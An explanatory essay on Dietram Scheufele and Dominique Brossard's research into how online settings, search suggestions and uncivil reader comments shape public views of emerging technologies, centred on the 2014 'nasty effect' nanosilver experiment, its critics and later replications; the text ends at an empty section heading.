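# Dietram Scheufele on online comments, incivility and public views of emerging technologies

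## Why Brossard and Scheufele thought the online setting of science news matters

Dietram Scheufele and Dominique Brossard are professors of life sciences communication at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. They study how people form opinions about science, especially emerging technologies, which are still in development or just coming into use. The risks and benefits of these technologies are uncertain, and many people know little about them. Around 2010, the two researchers' usual example was nanotechnology, which works with materials at the scale of billionths of a metre.

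In 2013 Brossard and Scheufele argued that views of emerging technologies depend partly on the setting in which people read about them. Newspaper readers in the 1980s saw a science story on a page that an editor had laid out, but online readers may find the same story through a search engine and see it next to a count of "likes" and above other readers' comments. The two researchers made this argument in a short joint article in the journal *Science* in January, and developed it that August in separate papers in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS).

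### The move online

Brossard and Scheufele's *Science, New Media, and the Public* (January 2013) opens with figures on American audiences. Nine in ten internet users turned to search engines for information. Of people looking for information about a specific scientific issue, 60% named the internet as their main source. Almost half of Americans relied on nontraditional online sources such as blogs, and only 12% relied on the online content of print newspapers and magazines.

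The shift online was less complete for following science news than for looking up specific questions. Brossard's essay of the same year, *Science, its publics and new media*, cites a study in which 62% of Americans still turned to traditional news brands for science, whether in print, on air or online. More than half of those who used only online-only sources were under 35. Many people hardly followed science at all. Scheufele's *Modern Citizenship or Policy Dead End?* (2011) reported survey data in which 82% of Americans had read science stories on the web once or never in the past week. Still, the US National Academies' review *Communicating Science Effectively* (2017) reports that 47% of Americans named the internet as their main source of science and technology news in 2014, up from 9% in 2001, while 6% named print newspapers.

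Brossard's PNAS paper, *New Media Landscapes and the Science Information Consumer*, deals with the same audiences. By 2006, 70% of American internet users had looked up a scientific term or concept online. Inside Higher Ed reported Brossard's warning that the order of search results could affect opinion on matters such as climate change and stem cells. Scientists' own habits were also changing. In 2010, a fifth of the neuroscientists and a quarter of the physicians in one survey read blogs or used social media at least once a day. Brossard concluded that theory about online environments had to develop faster for science to make good use of them.

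In the *Science* article, Brossard and Scheufele also suggest that online sources may help to narrow the gap in knowledge between highly educated readers and everybody else. Traditional science coverage can widen that gap because it tends to suit highly educated readers. The evidence comes from *Another (methodological) look at knowledge gaps and the Internet's potential* (Cacciatore, Scheufele and Corley, 2014), which used two nationally representative telephone surveys of Americans. It found that the gap could shrink or grow more slowly when less educated people made more use of science content on the internet and television, so the benefit is not limited to online news.

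Later work from the same research group suggests the gain is more conditional. Leona Su, Brossard, Scheufele and Michael Xenos compared what people of high and low socioeconomic status knew about nanotechnology, in a study described in *Mind the gap*, from UW–Madison's agriculture and life sciences college. Among people who seldom read science blogs, the two groups had similar factual scores, but in the low-status group, frequent blog readers scored lower. The survey was done at one point in time, so it cannot show whether the blogs confused these readers or something else about them explains the pattern. The same limit applies to another encouraging finding in the *Science* article, that heavier web users have more favourable attitudes to science, since people who like science may spend more time online.

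### Three things that had changed around the story

Brossard and Scheufele set three concerns against this gain, beginning with the decline of science journalism. Online media had grown at the expense of print and broadcasting, and editors had reduced or eliminated the space for science. The number of US newspapers with weekly science sections fell from 95 in 1989 to 19 by 2012. The National Academies give these figures in a passage on media trends that draws on Scheufele's PNAS essay, and NASW's *The further decline of science sections* (2013), a notice from the US association of science writers, credits the count to the *Columbia Journalism Review*. The Academies' report is not independent support for Scheufele's wider argument, since he was vice chair of the committee that wrote it.

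A count of weekly sections also misses the science that newspapers print on other pages, and the American case may not apply to other countries. In *From the preserves of the educated elite to virtually everywhere*, Vestergård and Nielsen collected every science article in Denmark's national newspapers for one November week in 1999 and one in 2012. Science made up about 4% of the news both times.

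The next concern was search engines. Google suggests search terms as a user types, and many users accept them. This makes those searches more common, so Google is more likely to suggest them again. In *Researchers: Online science news needs careful study*, Barncard (2013) reported for the university that Brossard called this a self-reinforcing spiral in which people see an ever smaller and more uniform set of news and opinion.

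This idea came from *Narrowing the Nano Discourse?*, a 2010 study by Ladwig, Anderson and colleagues, including Brossard and Scheufele. The team examined what people typed into Google about nanotechnology, what Google suggested to them, and what the resulting websites contained. Users searched less for economic terms in 2009 than in 2008. Google's suggestions featured health more than economics, and most of the online content had a health theme. The team saw this as a change in framing. Framing means presenting the same information in different ways, which leads audiences to interpret it differently. A reader who first reads about nanotechnology as a kind of medicine will ask different questions from one who first reads about it as an industry. The team cited plant biotechnology as a precedent. American coverage of it had shifted from economic promise to health and ethical risks by the late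 1990s. Regulation did not change, they wrote, but the industry grew more slowly.

The spiral is partly an inference. The study found a drift in two years of keyword data on one technology, but the same drift would appear if medical uses of nanotechnology had simply been in the news more. It also did not measure anyone's opinions. The concern is plausible because most searchers see little of the web. Liang and colleagues (2012) note that most users type short queries and do not go past the first page of results. Brossard said in UW–Madison CALS's *Does Google steer public discourse?* (2010) that similar spirals probably existed in other areas of public debate, a prediction the nanotechnology study could not confirm.

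Comments and other social cues were the last of the three. Brossard and Scheufele argued that the tweets, likes and readers' remarks that now surround a story can add meanings its author never intended. As an example, they cited a 2011 conference paper, an early report of their experiment on rude comments. They and their colleagues published the full study soon afterwards.

Incivility here means an offensive manner of discussion, such as name-calling, that hinders deliberation, whatever the comment's content. Risk perception is a person's own judgement of how risky something is. A predisposition is a value or attitude that a reader already holds, such as religiosity or support for the technology. Polarization is a widening of the gap between groups' views, which can happen without a change in the average view. The *Science* article claimed that uncivil comments polarized readers. Barncard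 wrote instead that readers saw more risk the less civil the comments were, which would be a shift in one direction and is therefore a different claim.

The article ends by warning that, without applied research on communicating science online, the dynamics of online systems might have "a stronger impact on public views about science than the specific research" that scientists want to convey. Brossard and Scheufele returned to this warning in 2022. The article does not compare the size of the two influences, so the warning is best read as a reason to do that applied research.

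### Weinberger's objection

David Weinberger, a writer on internet topics and author of *Too Big to Know*, replied within days in *Science as social object*, a post on Joho the Blog. He thought the article excellent but felt that Brossard and Scheufele had misunderstood the web by treating it as a medium, by which he meant something that content passes through, ideally with little added noise. On the web, he argued, a message moves only because people care enough to pass it on, even if they are mocking it or have misread it. To him, it was obvious that the dynamics of online communication affect the public more than the research does, since without them the research would have no effect beyond the scientific community. He saw no hope of separating research from the commentary on it as it circulates. As modest remedies, he suggested better education and more scientists joining the conversation.

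He is right about reach, but Brossard and Scheufele were worried about interpretation. A finding may need people to share it, and the impression it leaves may still depend on whether the previous reader's comment was polite. The need for sharing does not make that effect harmless or unavoidable.

Weinberger's picture also fits some parts of the web better than others. It suits links that friends send one another, but it suits search poorly, because a person who clicks the first result has not found it more interesting than a result on the second page, which they never saw. He is partly right about search, since Google's suggestions reflect what earlier users typed. His picture fits comment sections worst, because publishers own them and can change them. In *Science, its publics and new media*, Brossard describes the range of practice in 2013: the *New York Times* spent significant resources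 on moderation, other sites let readers vote comments up the list, and *Popular Science* shut its comments down. People will comment on research elsewhere on the web regardless, but an editor can decide what appears directly beneath an article.

Felicity Mellor, who teaches science communication at Imperial College London, raised a different difficulty in SciDev.Net's *Internet is 'valuable science resource but can bias discourse'* (2013). Mellor cautioned against assuming that communicators should try to "control public discourse". That caution applies to Brossard's suggestion to train science writers to choose keywords that lift their articles in search results, because the technique works as easily for a bad article as for a good one. Scheufele, however, told Barncard that the new environment should also carry public reactions back to scientists, and named fracking and synthetic biology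 as subjects that need public debate.

### Why more information may not settle opinion

The *Science* article focuses on the channel and says little about the reader, whom Scheufele discussed in his 2013 PNAS essay, *Communicating science in social settings*. The essay begins with three difficulties: some publics are less prepared than others to understand new findings, news media are weakening, and complex technologies raise ethical, legal and social questions.

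Scheufele had already given figures for the first difficulty in the 2011 paper. Four in five Americans felt they were not well informed about nanotechnology, and their scores on true/false questions about it had barely changed since 2004, though by then shops sold more than 1,000 products that used it. More than three in five could not identify the correct definition of a scientific experiment. Nanotechnology also has uses in fields as different as synthetic biology and weaponry, so it raises new ethical questions in many areas at once. Scheufele cited the ethicist Khushf's view that these questions arise faster than people can think them through.

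The obvious remedy, teaching people more, rests on the deficit model, the assumption that public scepticism about science comes from a lack of knowledge and that more information will cure it. Brossard admitted to having shared this assumption, telling UW–Madison CALS's *Communicating science in the digital age* that researchers in the field once thought a clear explanation would be enough to win the public's understanding and support. Scheufele's essay contrasts common assumptions with social research in four areas: the deficit model, trust in scientists, the role of the media, and personal values. He and Matthew Nisbet had made a similar complaint a year earlier in *Scientists' Intuitive Failures*, objecting that scientists argue about communication from intuition and neglect two decades of research on it.

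Scheufele presented much of the evidence at a workshop that the National Research Council's *Public Engagement on Genetically Modified Organisms* (2015) summarizes. He described a study of attitudes to embryonic stem cell research in which highly religious participants who knew more about stem cells were no more supportive than those who knew less. Dan Kahan of Yale reported a sharper pattern for climate change: as scientific literacy rises, concern rises among liberals and falls among conservatives.

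Scheufele showed that the share of Americans with "a great deal of confidence" in the scientific community had stayed roughly level since the early 1980s. A general collapse of trust therefore cannot explain public disputes over science, although a level average could hide growing differences in trust between groups. Kahan's experiments suggest that people can trust scientists in general and still reject a particular one. People tended to accept a scientist as an expert when the scientist's position suited their own cultural outlook, and to dismiss the scientist otherwise.

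In this account, news media matter more for the issues they emphasize than for what they teach. The National Academies' review reports that public concern about an issue usually rises after news attention to it does, and that in laboratory experiments, people who watched a week of newscasts came to rank the lead topics among the country's main problems. The review notes that more is known about such effects in traditional news than online.

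Personal values connect these findings through motivated reasoning, which means judging information by whether it fits what one already believes or values. Scheufele told the workshop that scientists do it too. In his group's surveys of leading scientists, personal ideology predicted their views on regulating new technology even after the researchers accounted for field and seniority. People use their values as a shortcut because nobody has time to gather all the information on every question, so the habit is not simply a failing.

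David Goldston of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, warned the same workshop not to "overcorrect". Goldston said that facts do matter in political debates about science, but nobody knows in advance which facts will matter, or when. The stem cell and climate results are compatible with that. They concern issues on which religious or political camps had already formed, and they show that knowledge does not lead everyone to the same view, but not that it has no effect.

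With that qualification, the essay supplies the mechanism missing from the *Science* article. If readers know little about a technology and use their values to judge what they are told, then anything around a story that brings those values to mind, perhaps a row in the comments, could matter as much as the facts in the story.

But evidence that values shape readers' views is not enough to show that comments do too. Motivated reasoning could also mean that rude comments have no effect, because readers' values may already have settled the matter. Brossard's polling figures on genetically modified food suggest that many people are not in that position: about 10% of Americans were firmly against the use of biotechnology in food plants, another 10% were strongly in favour, and roughly a third did not care. Only an experiment could show whether the tone of a few comments can move readers in any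 of these groups.

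## The 2014 experiment on rude comments and nanotechnology

The full study of rude comments appeared in the *Journal of Computer-Mediated Communication*, online in 2013 and in print in April 2014. Ashley Anderson, by then at George Mason University, led it with Brossard, Scheufele, Michael Xenos and Peter Ladwig. In *The "Nasty Effect"*, Anderson, Brossard and colleagues (2014) asked whether incivility influences "lurkers", people who read online discussions without joining in. Lurkers may still think over what others write, so rude comments could affect them even if they never reply. The "nasty effect" is the researchers' finding that uncivil comments pushed readers with different predispositions further apart in the risk they perceived.

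### What the participants read and answered

The experiment took place online with 1,183 American adults from a representative sample. That number comes from MPR News' *Are online comments 'bad for science'?* (2013), but the university's press release, *Trolls win* (2013), gives 2,338 and does not explain the difference.

Everyone read the same post about nanosilver, tiny particles of silver that kill bacteria but may contaminate water. The post looked like an entry on a Canadian newspaper's blog. Brossard said in an NPR interview, WFDD's *Nasty effect: how comments color comprehension*, that the team wrote it with a science writer to make sure it favoured neither the risks nor the benefits.

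Invented reader comments appeared below the post, some supportive of the technology and some wary of it. Half of the participants, chosen at random, saw polite comments, and the other half saw the same points with name-calling or swearing added. In one rude comment, a supporter called anyone who could not see the benefits of nanotechnology in such products "an idiot". In another, a critic wrote, "You're stupid if you're not thinking of the risks for the fish" and other wildlife in water tainted with silver. The polite and rude comments matched in content, length and intensity, so tone was the only intended difference. Brossard told NPR that the insults were quite tame by the standards of the web.

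The researchers had asked participants about their attitudes to nanotechnology before they read anything, according to UMSL (2013), a University of Missouri–St. Louis course blog. They also recorded how religious participants were and how familiar they felt with the technology. After reading, participants rated nanotechnology on a five-point scale, from 1 (the benefits far outweigh the risks) to 5 (the risks far outweigh the benefits). The researchers compared the two halves of the sample. No group read the post without comments.

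The scale measures what people thought of nanotechnology, not what they thought the post had reported. In a *New York Times* article that MPR News quotes, Brossard and Scheufele wrote that uncivil comments often changed a participant's interpretation of the story itself. The risk ratings cannot show that, because a reader could remember the post accurately and still become more worried about nanotechnology.

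### Why the researchers chose nanotechnology

Few people knew much about nanotechnology, so Anderson and colleagues saw a rare chance to study attitudes as they formed. When Kahan, Slovic and colleagues surveyed Americans in December 2006 for *Affect, Values, and Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions*, 89% still gave an opinion on whether the technology's risks would outweigh its benefits after reading only a short neutral description. The best predictor of that opinion was how nanotechnology made them feel.

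Brossard told NPR that the effect was likely to occur with other complicated issues, such as climate change. The experiment gives limited support for that. Many people already have firm views on climate change, so a stranger's rudeness may influence them less.

### Four predictions and their results

The researchers tested for two kinds of effect. A direct effect is the average difference a treatment makes across all participants. An interaction effect is a difference in how a treatment affects different kinds of participants. A treatment can have a clear interaction effect and no direct effect. For example, if rude comments raised perceived risk by half a point among opponents of a technology and lowered it by half a point among an equal number of supporters, the average would not change, but the two groups would be a point further apart.

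Philippines Basic Education's *On Online Trolls and Blogs* (2013), a post on an education blog, lists the four hypotheses with their results. One was that seeing uncivil comments would directly increase the risk people perceived. The researchers found no significant direct effect, meaning that any average difference was small enough to be due to chance. This contradicts both Barncard's account of the study and Brossard's own remark on NPR that people who saw the rude comments "became more against the technology".

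The other three hypotheses were about interaction effects. The researchers expected rude comments to lower perceived risk among strong supporters of nanotechnology and raise it among highly religious people, and both interactions were significant. When the comments were uncivil, supporters tended to report less risk, while people with low support tended to report more. Highly religious people also tended to report more risk, and less religious people tended to report less.

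They also expected rude comments to lower perceived risk among people who felt familiar with nanotechnology, but the interaction between familiarity and incivility was not significant. Feeling familiar with a subject differs from knowing about it and may partly reflect a person's values. Kahan and Rejeski (2009) report in *Toward a Comprehensive Strategy for Nanotechnology Risk Communication* that people who said they were familiar with nanotechnology were much more likely to hold individualistic and hierarchical values.

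Joseph Reagle, who studies online communities, read the size of the significant effects from the paper's graphs for a blog post, *Polarizing comments*. The table gives perceived risk on the five-point scale.

| Participants | Civil comments | Uncivil comments | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low support for nanotechnology | 3.25 | 3.50 | +0.25 |
| High support for nanotechnology | 3.00 | 2.85 | −0.15 |
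| High religiosity | 3.14 | 3.28 | +0.14 |

Low and high supporters were 0.25 points apart among people who read civil comments and 0.65 points apart among those who read uncivil ones. The difference of 0.40 points is a tenth of the scale's four-point range, and Reagle considered an effect of this order notable but not earth-shattering. This pattern also explains why there was no significant direct effect. If the two groups of supporters were equally large, the overall average would be only 0.05 points higher with uncivil comments (3.175) than with civil ones (3.125).

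All these values are near the middle of the scale. Even the high supporters who read polite comments thought, on average, that the risks and benefits were about equal. The rude comments moved people slightly to either side of that point and did not split them into enthusiasts and alarmed opponents.

Reagle also reports that Anderson and colleagues' statistical model explained 17% of the variance, meaning it accounted for 17% of the differences between people's answers. The model included demographics, media use, support for science and other factors as well as incivility, so the figure doesn't measure the effect of the comments alone. It is normal for a model to leave most of the variation in opinions of this kind unexplained. Kahan and colleagues explained 18% of the variation in their own survey with a different set of factors, and 29% once they added people's feelings about nanotechnology.

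### How rudeness might divide readers

Anderson and colleagues recognized that strong values might weaken the effect of incivility, but they also described a process by which such values would increase it. The results fit the second process better.

Readers start by using their values as a shortcut, as Scheufele had described. When they come across name-calling in the comments, they find it hostile, which makes them rely more on their values and less on the information in front of them. Since readers have different values, their judgements move apart.

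The researchers controlled the tone of the comments and measured readers' support for nanotechnology, religiosity, felt familiarity with the technology and final judgement of its risks. The steps between reading the comments and judging the risks are inferences. The reported results do not show whether readers found the comments hostile, thought about their values or paid less attention to the post. A follow-up study could ask readers how hostile the comments seemed and test what they remembered of the post.

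Brossard gave a slightly different explanation on NPR, saying that people seemed to use rudeness itself as the mental shortcut. In its simplest form, this would mean that readers treat a nasty argument as a sign of a troubling technology. Rude comments should then make most readers more worried, but the experiment found no such direct effect. Anderson's explanation fits the results better because it predicts that some readers will become more worried and others less.

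The religiosity result is better evidence for that version than the support result. Supporting nanotechnology is close to judging that its benefits outweigh its risks, so the support result may only show that people became surer of an opinion they already had. Religiosity is a more general value that people could apply to a technology they had never considered.

The familiarity result provides little evidence about the mechanism. If people rely on their values because they know little, rude comments should widen the gap between supporters and opponents most among readers who are unfamiliar with the technology. The researchers' hypothesis was instead about whether rude comments lowered perceived risk among people who felt familiar with it. A small Zurich replication, *Gibt es den "Nasty Effect"?* (2020), provides some contrary evidence, because it found the effect for nuclear power, the better-known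 technology, but not for nanotechnology.

### Could the article have divided readers by itself?

Kahan's research suggests a different reason the participants might have disagreed. In the 2006 study, about 1,500 people read only the neutral description of nanotechnology. About 350 others also read one paragraph about possible benefits, including food containers that kill bacteria and new treatments for disease, and one about possible risks, including harm from breathing in the materials and invisible monitoring devices. Neither group saw any insults before comparing the risks and benefits on a four-point scale. Unlike in the comments experiment, a higher score meant greater benefits.

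The added information barely changed the average, which was 2.66 without it and 2.65 with it. But it divided people by cultural outlook, which Kahan and colleagues had measured on two dimensions. Hierarchs prefer a society in which differences such as class and gender determine people's rights and duties, and egalitarians do not. Individualists want people to provide for themselves without interference, while communitarians want society to secure everyone's basic needs.

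Without the information, hierarchical individualists averaged 2.65 and egalitarian communitarians 2.73, a difference that chance could explain. With it, the averages were 2.81 and 2.57. The gap between the groups therefore shifted by 0.32 points, about a tenth of the scale's range. That is roughly the same proportion as in the comments experiment, although the groups and questions were different. The evidence was weaker when the team compared all hierarchs with all egalitarians. *Nature Nanotechnology* published the study in 2009 as *Cultural Cognition of the Risks and Benefits of Nanotechnology*.

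Kahan's explanation is cultural cognition, a form of motivated reasoning in which people's beliefs about risks fit their cultural values. People who admire commerce and industry have a motive to doubt that a product is dangerous, because the danger might justify restrictions. People who blame commerce for inequality more readily believe it is dangerous. A later experiment that Kahan and Rejeski summarize supports this. When the researchers drew attention to nanotechnology in consumer goods, individualists saw more benefit, while egalitarians and communitarians saw more risk. When they drew attention to its use in monitoring pollution, the pattern reversed.

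The nanosilver post could therefore have divided its readers before they reached the comments. If every participant had seen rude comments, nobody could tell whether the 0.65-point gap came from the comments, the post or earlier opinions. Randomly assigning people to rude or civil comments solves this problem because the two halves of a large sample should be much alike in their values, knowledge and earlier opinions. Both halves also read the same post, so any division it caused should be about equal in both. The 0.25-point gap among readers of civil comments includes that division. The additional 0.40 points among readers of rude comments must come from the difference in tone, apart from the effect of chance.

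However, the experiment had no group that saw no comments, so it cannot show whether the rude comments, the polite ones or both caused the difference. Brossard told NPR that people who saw polite comments did not really change their views, but polite comments may have brought supporters and opponents closer together than they would have been after reading the post alone. In that case, part of the 0.40 would be a benefit of civility rather than a harm of rudeness. This matters to an editor choosing between moderating comments and removing them.

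The researchers also randomized only the tone of the comments. They could not assign people to be religious, and religious people may differ from others in age, politics or education. Rude comments had different effects on more and less religious readers, but the reason could be something that tends to go with religiosity.

Cultural cognition may help explain why tone matters. In another experiment that Kahan and Rejeski describe, people tended to side with fictional experts who seemed to share their values, whichever view of nanotechnology those experts took. Readers might judge commenters the same way and take an insult from the other side as a sign that people on that side are not like them. Anderson and colleagues' experiment cannot test this idea because both sides were rude. An experiment in which only the supporters or only the critics were rude could test it.

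## How large and how reliable the effect is

Brossard and Scheufele made their boldest claims for the experiment in *This Story Stinks*, a March 2013 essay for the *New York Times* that also ran elsewhere as *Reader comments reduce credibility of online stories*. They wrote that rude comments had polarized the participants and had often changed their interpretation of the news story itself. Comments "can significantly distort what other readers think was reported in the first place", they wrote. They thought the distortion was hard to quantify but "bound to be quite substantial", especially for science news.

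The published result is narrower, since the experiment measured perceived risk, not what readers thought the post had reported. The second headline is even less accurate, because the reported outcome was not the story's credibility either. Brossard and Scheufele also wrote that a personal attack in a comment was enough to make participants see a greater downside than before. That amounts to a general rise in perceived risk, the hypothesis the study failed to support. It also implies that each person's view changed, whereas the risk figures compare two groups after they had read the comments.

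Reagle traced the wording from the journal paper to the *Science* article, the newspaper essay and then the podcasts. In *Polarizing comments* he quotes one podcast host who said that people are "grossly affected" by the comments they read on science news. The word "significant" may have caused some of the confusion, because newspaper readers take it to mean "large", which is not its statistical meaning.

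On 24 September 2013 the magazine *Popular Science* stopped taking comments on most new articles. Its online content director, Suzanne LaBarre, wrote in *Why We're Shutting Off Our Comments* that trolls and automated spam were overwhelming the discussion. LaBarre cited the experiment and quoted the essay at length to argue that even a few hostile commenters could skew how readers saw a story. LaBarre also reasoned that commenters shape public opinion, which shapes policy, which in turn affects what research gets funded. The Wisconsin group later listed the decision among the impacts of its study in *Incorporating Science Communication Research into the University Classroom* (Anderson, Brossard and colleagues, 2014).

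The experiment only weakly supports that decision. It had no comment-free group, so it did not test closing a comment section. It comes closer to testing a moderator who removes the insults and leaves the arguments. It also did not test the later steps in LaBarre's argument, from opinion to policy to funding. The researchers had not asked for closure either. The essay mentions it as one option alongside rules and moderators, and Brossard told NPR, in the interview that WFDD carried, that she did not mean to suggest heavy editing of comments.

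### Why the critics' numbers differ

The day after the announcement, Marie-Claire Shanahan, a science education researcher at the University of Calgary, responded with *Please don't blindly follow PopSci's lead and get rid of comment spaces*. She objected less to the experiment than to the gap between the paper and the essay. She also thought closing comments would lose something useful. In an earlier study of comments on four health stories in Canada's *Globe and Mail*, she had found that patients corrected a reporter's account of their condition and that commenters asked a doctor for evidence, which the doctor then supplied.

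Elizabeth Suhay, a political scientist at American University, made a similar case in *Comment threads are messy, but so is democracy* (Good Authority, 2014). She called the paper excellent but its public reputation exaggerated. Suhay, Shanahan and Reagle all describe the effect as small, but the numbers they give measure different things.

| Figure | Who gives it | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
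| 1.4% and 1.8% | Shanahan | Extra change in perceived risk under rude comments for each one-point difference in religiosity or support, as a share of five points |
| 3–5% | *Polarizing comments* | How far the average of one group moved, as a share of five points |
| 10% | Good Authority | How much the gap between supporters and opponents grew, as a share of the scale's four-point range |
| About 1% | Shanahan | Variance explained by the two interaction effects |
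| At most 3% | Good Authority | Variance attributable to reading rude instead of polite comments |

Shanahan's first two percentages are so small because they describe people who differ by only one point on a ten-point scale. By her reading of the coefficients, rude comments changed the risk rating by an extra 0.09 points for each point of support. Two readers about four and a half points apart in support would then differ by an extra 0.40 points, which is the widening in Reagle's figures. Reagle's 3–5% counts each side's movement separately, while Suhay's 10% adds the two together.

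Variance is the average squared distance of people's answers from the mean, and squaring shrinks small shifts. Suppose there are as many supporters as opponents and answers typically lie about one point from the mean, which makes the variance 1. If the gap between the camps grows by 0.40 points, each camp's average in each condition is 0.10 points from where it would be if tone affected both camps alike. The square of 0.10 is 0.01, or 1% of the variance. The same result can therefore be reported as 1% of the variance or as a gap that grows from 0.25 to 0.65 points. Both descriptions are accurate, but neither fits the essay's phrase "much more polarized" very well, because both camps stayed near the middle of the scale.

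Shanahan noticed that the signs in the paper's table of results seemed to be reversed, as if religious readers saw less risk when comments were rude and supporters saw more. She relied on the text instead, in case the mistake was hers. The values Reagle took from the graphs agree with the text. The researchers may have coded the polite condition as 1 and the rude one as 0, which would reverse the signs, but this is a guess.

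### The other 83%

The study's full model explained 17% of the variance, and the most popular argument against the study began with that figure. Shanahan inferred that 83% of what influenced readers was unrelated to anything the researchers measured. In the blog post *Turning Off Comments?*, a biologist compared the effect with that unexplained 83% and called it "a big nothingburger". Columbia Journalism Review (2013) then reported that 83% of the influence came from factors unrelated to the comments, which wrongly suggests that the comments accounted for the other 17%.

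The argument fails for a randomized experiment. Suppose a drug lowers everybody's blood pressure by 5 points, and half the patients in a trial take it. If patients' readings typically lie 15 points from the average, the drug would explain less than 3% of the variance, even though it worked for every patient who took it. The rest would come from the many other reasons people's blood pressure differs. In the comments experiment, the unexplained variance includes the effects of everything else that shapes opinions of nanotechnology, as well as guesses by people who had barely heard of it. Because the researchers assigned people at random, this other variation makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it, and the significance test already accounts for the imprecision.

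*Turning Off Comments?* argues more convincingly that a policy decision should depend on the size of an effect as well as its statistical significance. A shift of a quarter of a point among opponents of a technology is a weak reason to close a forum, but it could justify a much milder step, such as deleting the word "idiot".

### Could the effect be larger outside the experiment?

Brossard responded to the criticism that the effect was small by saying, in effect, that the study had tested only mild incivility. She asked on NPR what would happen when people were "much more outrageous". Scheufele expected a stronger effect on more heated subjects. He told Mother Jones (2013) that controversy in the comments on climate change "falls on more fertile ground" because readers bring established values to it, though the magazine added that this still needed study. Settled views may also be harder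 to change, which would weaken the effect.

The usual comment thread may contain fewer insults than the experiment did, though harsher ones. Suhay and her co-authors found that about 10% of comments on five independent political blogs were uncivil, and only 4% on blogs belonging to two newspapers. A separate study of the *Arizona Daily Star*'s site found that 22% of comments were uncivil.

It is not clear how much the proportion of uncivil comments matters. Lu, Liang and Masullo (2023), in *User comments as news quality*, found in an American experiment that readers thought less of the news when a higher proportion of the comments was uncivil. Another experiment used threads of six comments, of which none, one, three or all six were uncivil. Uncivil comments could increase readers' hostile thoughts, but more of them did not increase those thoughts further. The two findings do not strictly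 contradict each other, because the experiments measured different reactions.

Small shifts could also add up, over many readers or over many visits by the same reader. If a million people read a thread, a small average shift may change whether some thousands of them accept or refuse a product, provided that the shift lasts until they have to decide. Accumulation in a single reader needs evidence, because people might instead get used to insults and stop noticing them. The nearest test concerns political posts rather than comments. Beckwith, in *Platform-independent experiment shows tweaking X's feed can alter political attitudes*, summarizes an experiment that used a browser extension to reorder people's feeds on the social network X. Modest changes in how much hostile political content people saw altered their feelings towards the opposing party within days. This makes accumulation more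 believable, but it does not show that opinions of a technology drift further apart with every rude thread. The follow-up studies of the nasty effect have not tested this directly or compared mild with severe insults on the original measure of risk.

### Replications and extensions

Suhay argued in 2014 that editors should wait for replications before taking major steps. The original estimate, a widening of 0.40 points, was fairly imprecise. If answers typically lie one point from the mean, as assumed earlier, a sample of 1,183 gives a margin of error of about 0.23 points, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.6.

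The 2020 Zurich replication, *Gibt es den "Nasty Effect"?*, had 162 participants. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to read about nanotechnology or nuclear power and added a measure of how strongly people held their predispositions. The nasty effect appeared only for nuclear power, where it depended on their predispositions, as one would expect from Scheufele's remark about fertile ground.

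An even split of the 162 participants gives 81 people per technology, or about 40 for each tone of comment, compared with nearly 600 for each tone in the original study. This raises the margin of error on the widening to almost 0.9 points. If the true effect for nanotechnology were 0.40, as in the original study, an experiment of this size would detect it only about one time in seven. A null result was therefore likely whether or not the effect exists. The positive result for nuclear power is only slightly stronger evidence. On a similar scale, an effect would have to appear more than twice as large as the original one to reach significance in such a sample, so significant effects found in small studies tend to be overestimates. Finding a significant effect for one technology but not the other also doesn't prove that the two differ.

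The Wisconsin researchers later studied how comments affect views of the news story rather than views of risk. In *Toxic Talk*, Anderson, Yeo and colleagues (2018) showed people a blog post on nuclear energy or nanotechnology with comments and asked how biased the post was. Perceived bias was greatest among political conservatives who had seen uncivil comments. This finding is closer than the 2014 paper's to the *New York Times* claim that comments change how people see the story, though it was published five years after that claim. It still concerns only whether readers thought the post was fair, and a reader can call a post biased and report its contents correctly. Brossard, Scheufele and Xenos co-wrote both papers, so the second is an extension by the same team and not an independent check.

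The damage may also spread from the story to its publisher. In *Toxic atmosphere effect*, Masullo, Tenenboim and Lu (2021) drew on two American experiments to argue that uncivil threads lead people to see a whole news outlet as less credible. That is a shift in one direction, which does not require readers with different values to move apart.

A preregistered German experiment made the comparison that the 2014 study lacked. The researchers recorded their hypotheses and methods beforehand, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results later. They showed two social media posts by invented scientists to 1,246 internet users, representative of the country in age, gender and education. Half saw the posts without comments, and the other half saw two abusive comments under each post. These comments mocked the scientist's competence or looks and were much nastier than "you're an idiot".

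Trust in the attacked scientists was 3.65 on a five-point scale without the abuse and 3.39 with it. The difference is about a third of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely answers spread, and the researchers called it quite small. Trust in scientists generally did not change (3.69 without abuse, 3.71 with it). Agreement with one scientist's claim that rising carbon dioxide levels threaten human nutrition did not change either, but this was a weak test because participants saw the claim later in the questionnaire, not beside the insults.

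In Germany too, the effect depended on readers' existing attitudes. Trust fell more among people who already saw scientists as an elite set against ordinary people. It fell by 0.38 points among those who held this view much more strongly than average and by 0.17 points among those who held it much less strongly. The gap between the two groups therefore grew, as in the nanosilver experiment. But both groups lost trust, whereas supporters of nanotechnology in the earlier experiment had come to favor it more.

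In *When the public disagrees*, Nowak and Krämer (2025) showed 301 Germans three posts by invented experts on the long-term effects of COVID-19, each with one comment that was neutral, critical or angry. The type of comment had no overall effect on the credibility of the posts or the trustworthiness of the experts. People's earlier attitudes to COVID-19 predicted their trust much better. Yet according to the abstract, angry comments significantly reduce trust, mainly when the expert relies on anecdotes. That claim rests on a comparison between experts who cited research and experts who told anecdotes, both under angry comments, so it does not show what effect the anger had. Experts who cited research even scored higher for integrity under an angry comment (5.80 out of 7) than under a neutral one (5.40). The angry comments also contained no name-calling of the expert, so the study is evidence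 about anger more than about incivility, and one comment per post is little exposure.

Recent work supports one step in the mechanism that the 2014 paper did not measure, the emotional reaction. Rosenberg (2025), in *Incivility makes me angrier than uncivil disagreement*, used news comments in a population-based survey experiment and found that incivility made readers more anxious and angry, whether or not it came with disagreement. There is also evidence that political incivility widens the gap between how people see their own party's voters and the other party's. *The Causal Effects of Political Incivility in Social Media Discussions* reports a preregistered experiment in which researchers built a mobile app with a feed of simulated users and varied how rude the political talk was. Participants who had the rude feed thought worse of the other party's voters and no differently of their own.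 They felt less comfortable sharing their views and commented less on political posts, but they wrote more posts of their own and used more insults in them.

### What the pooled studies add

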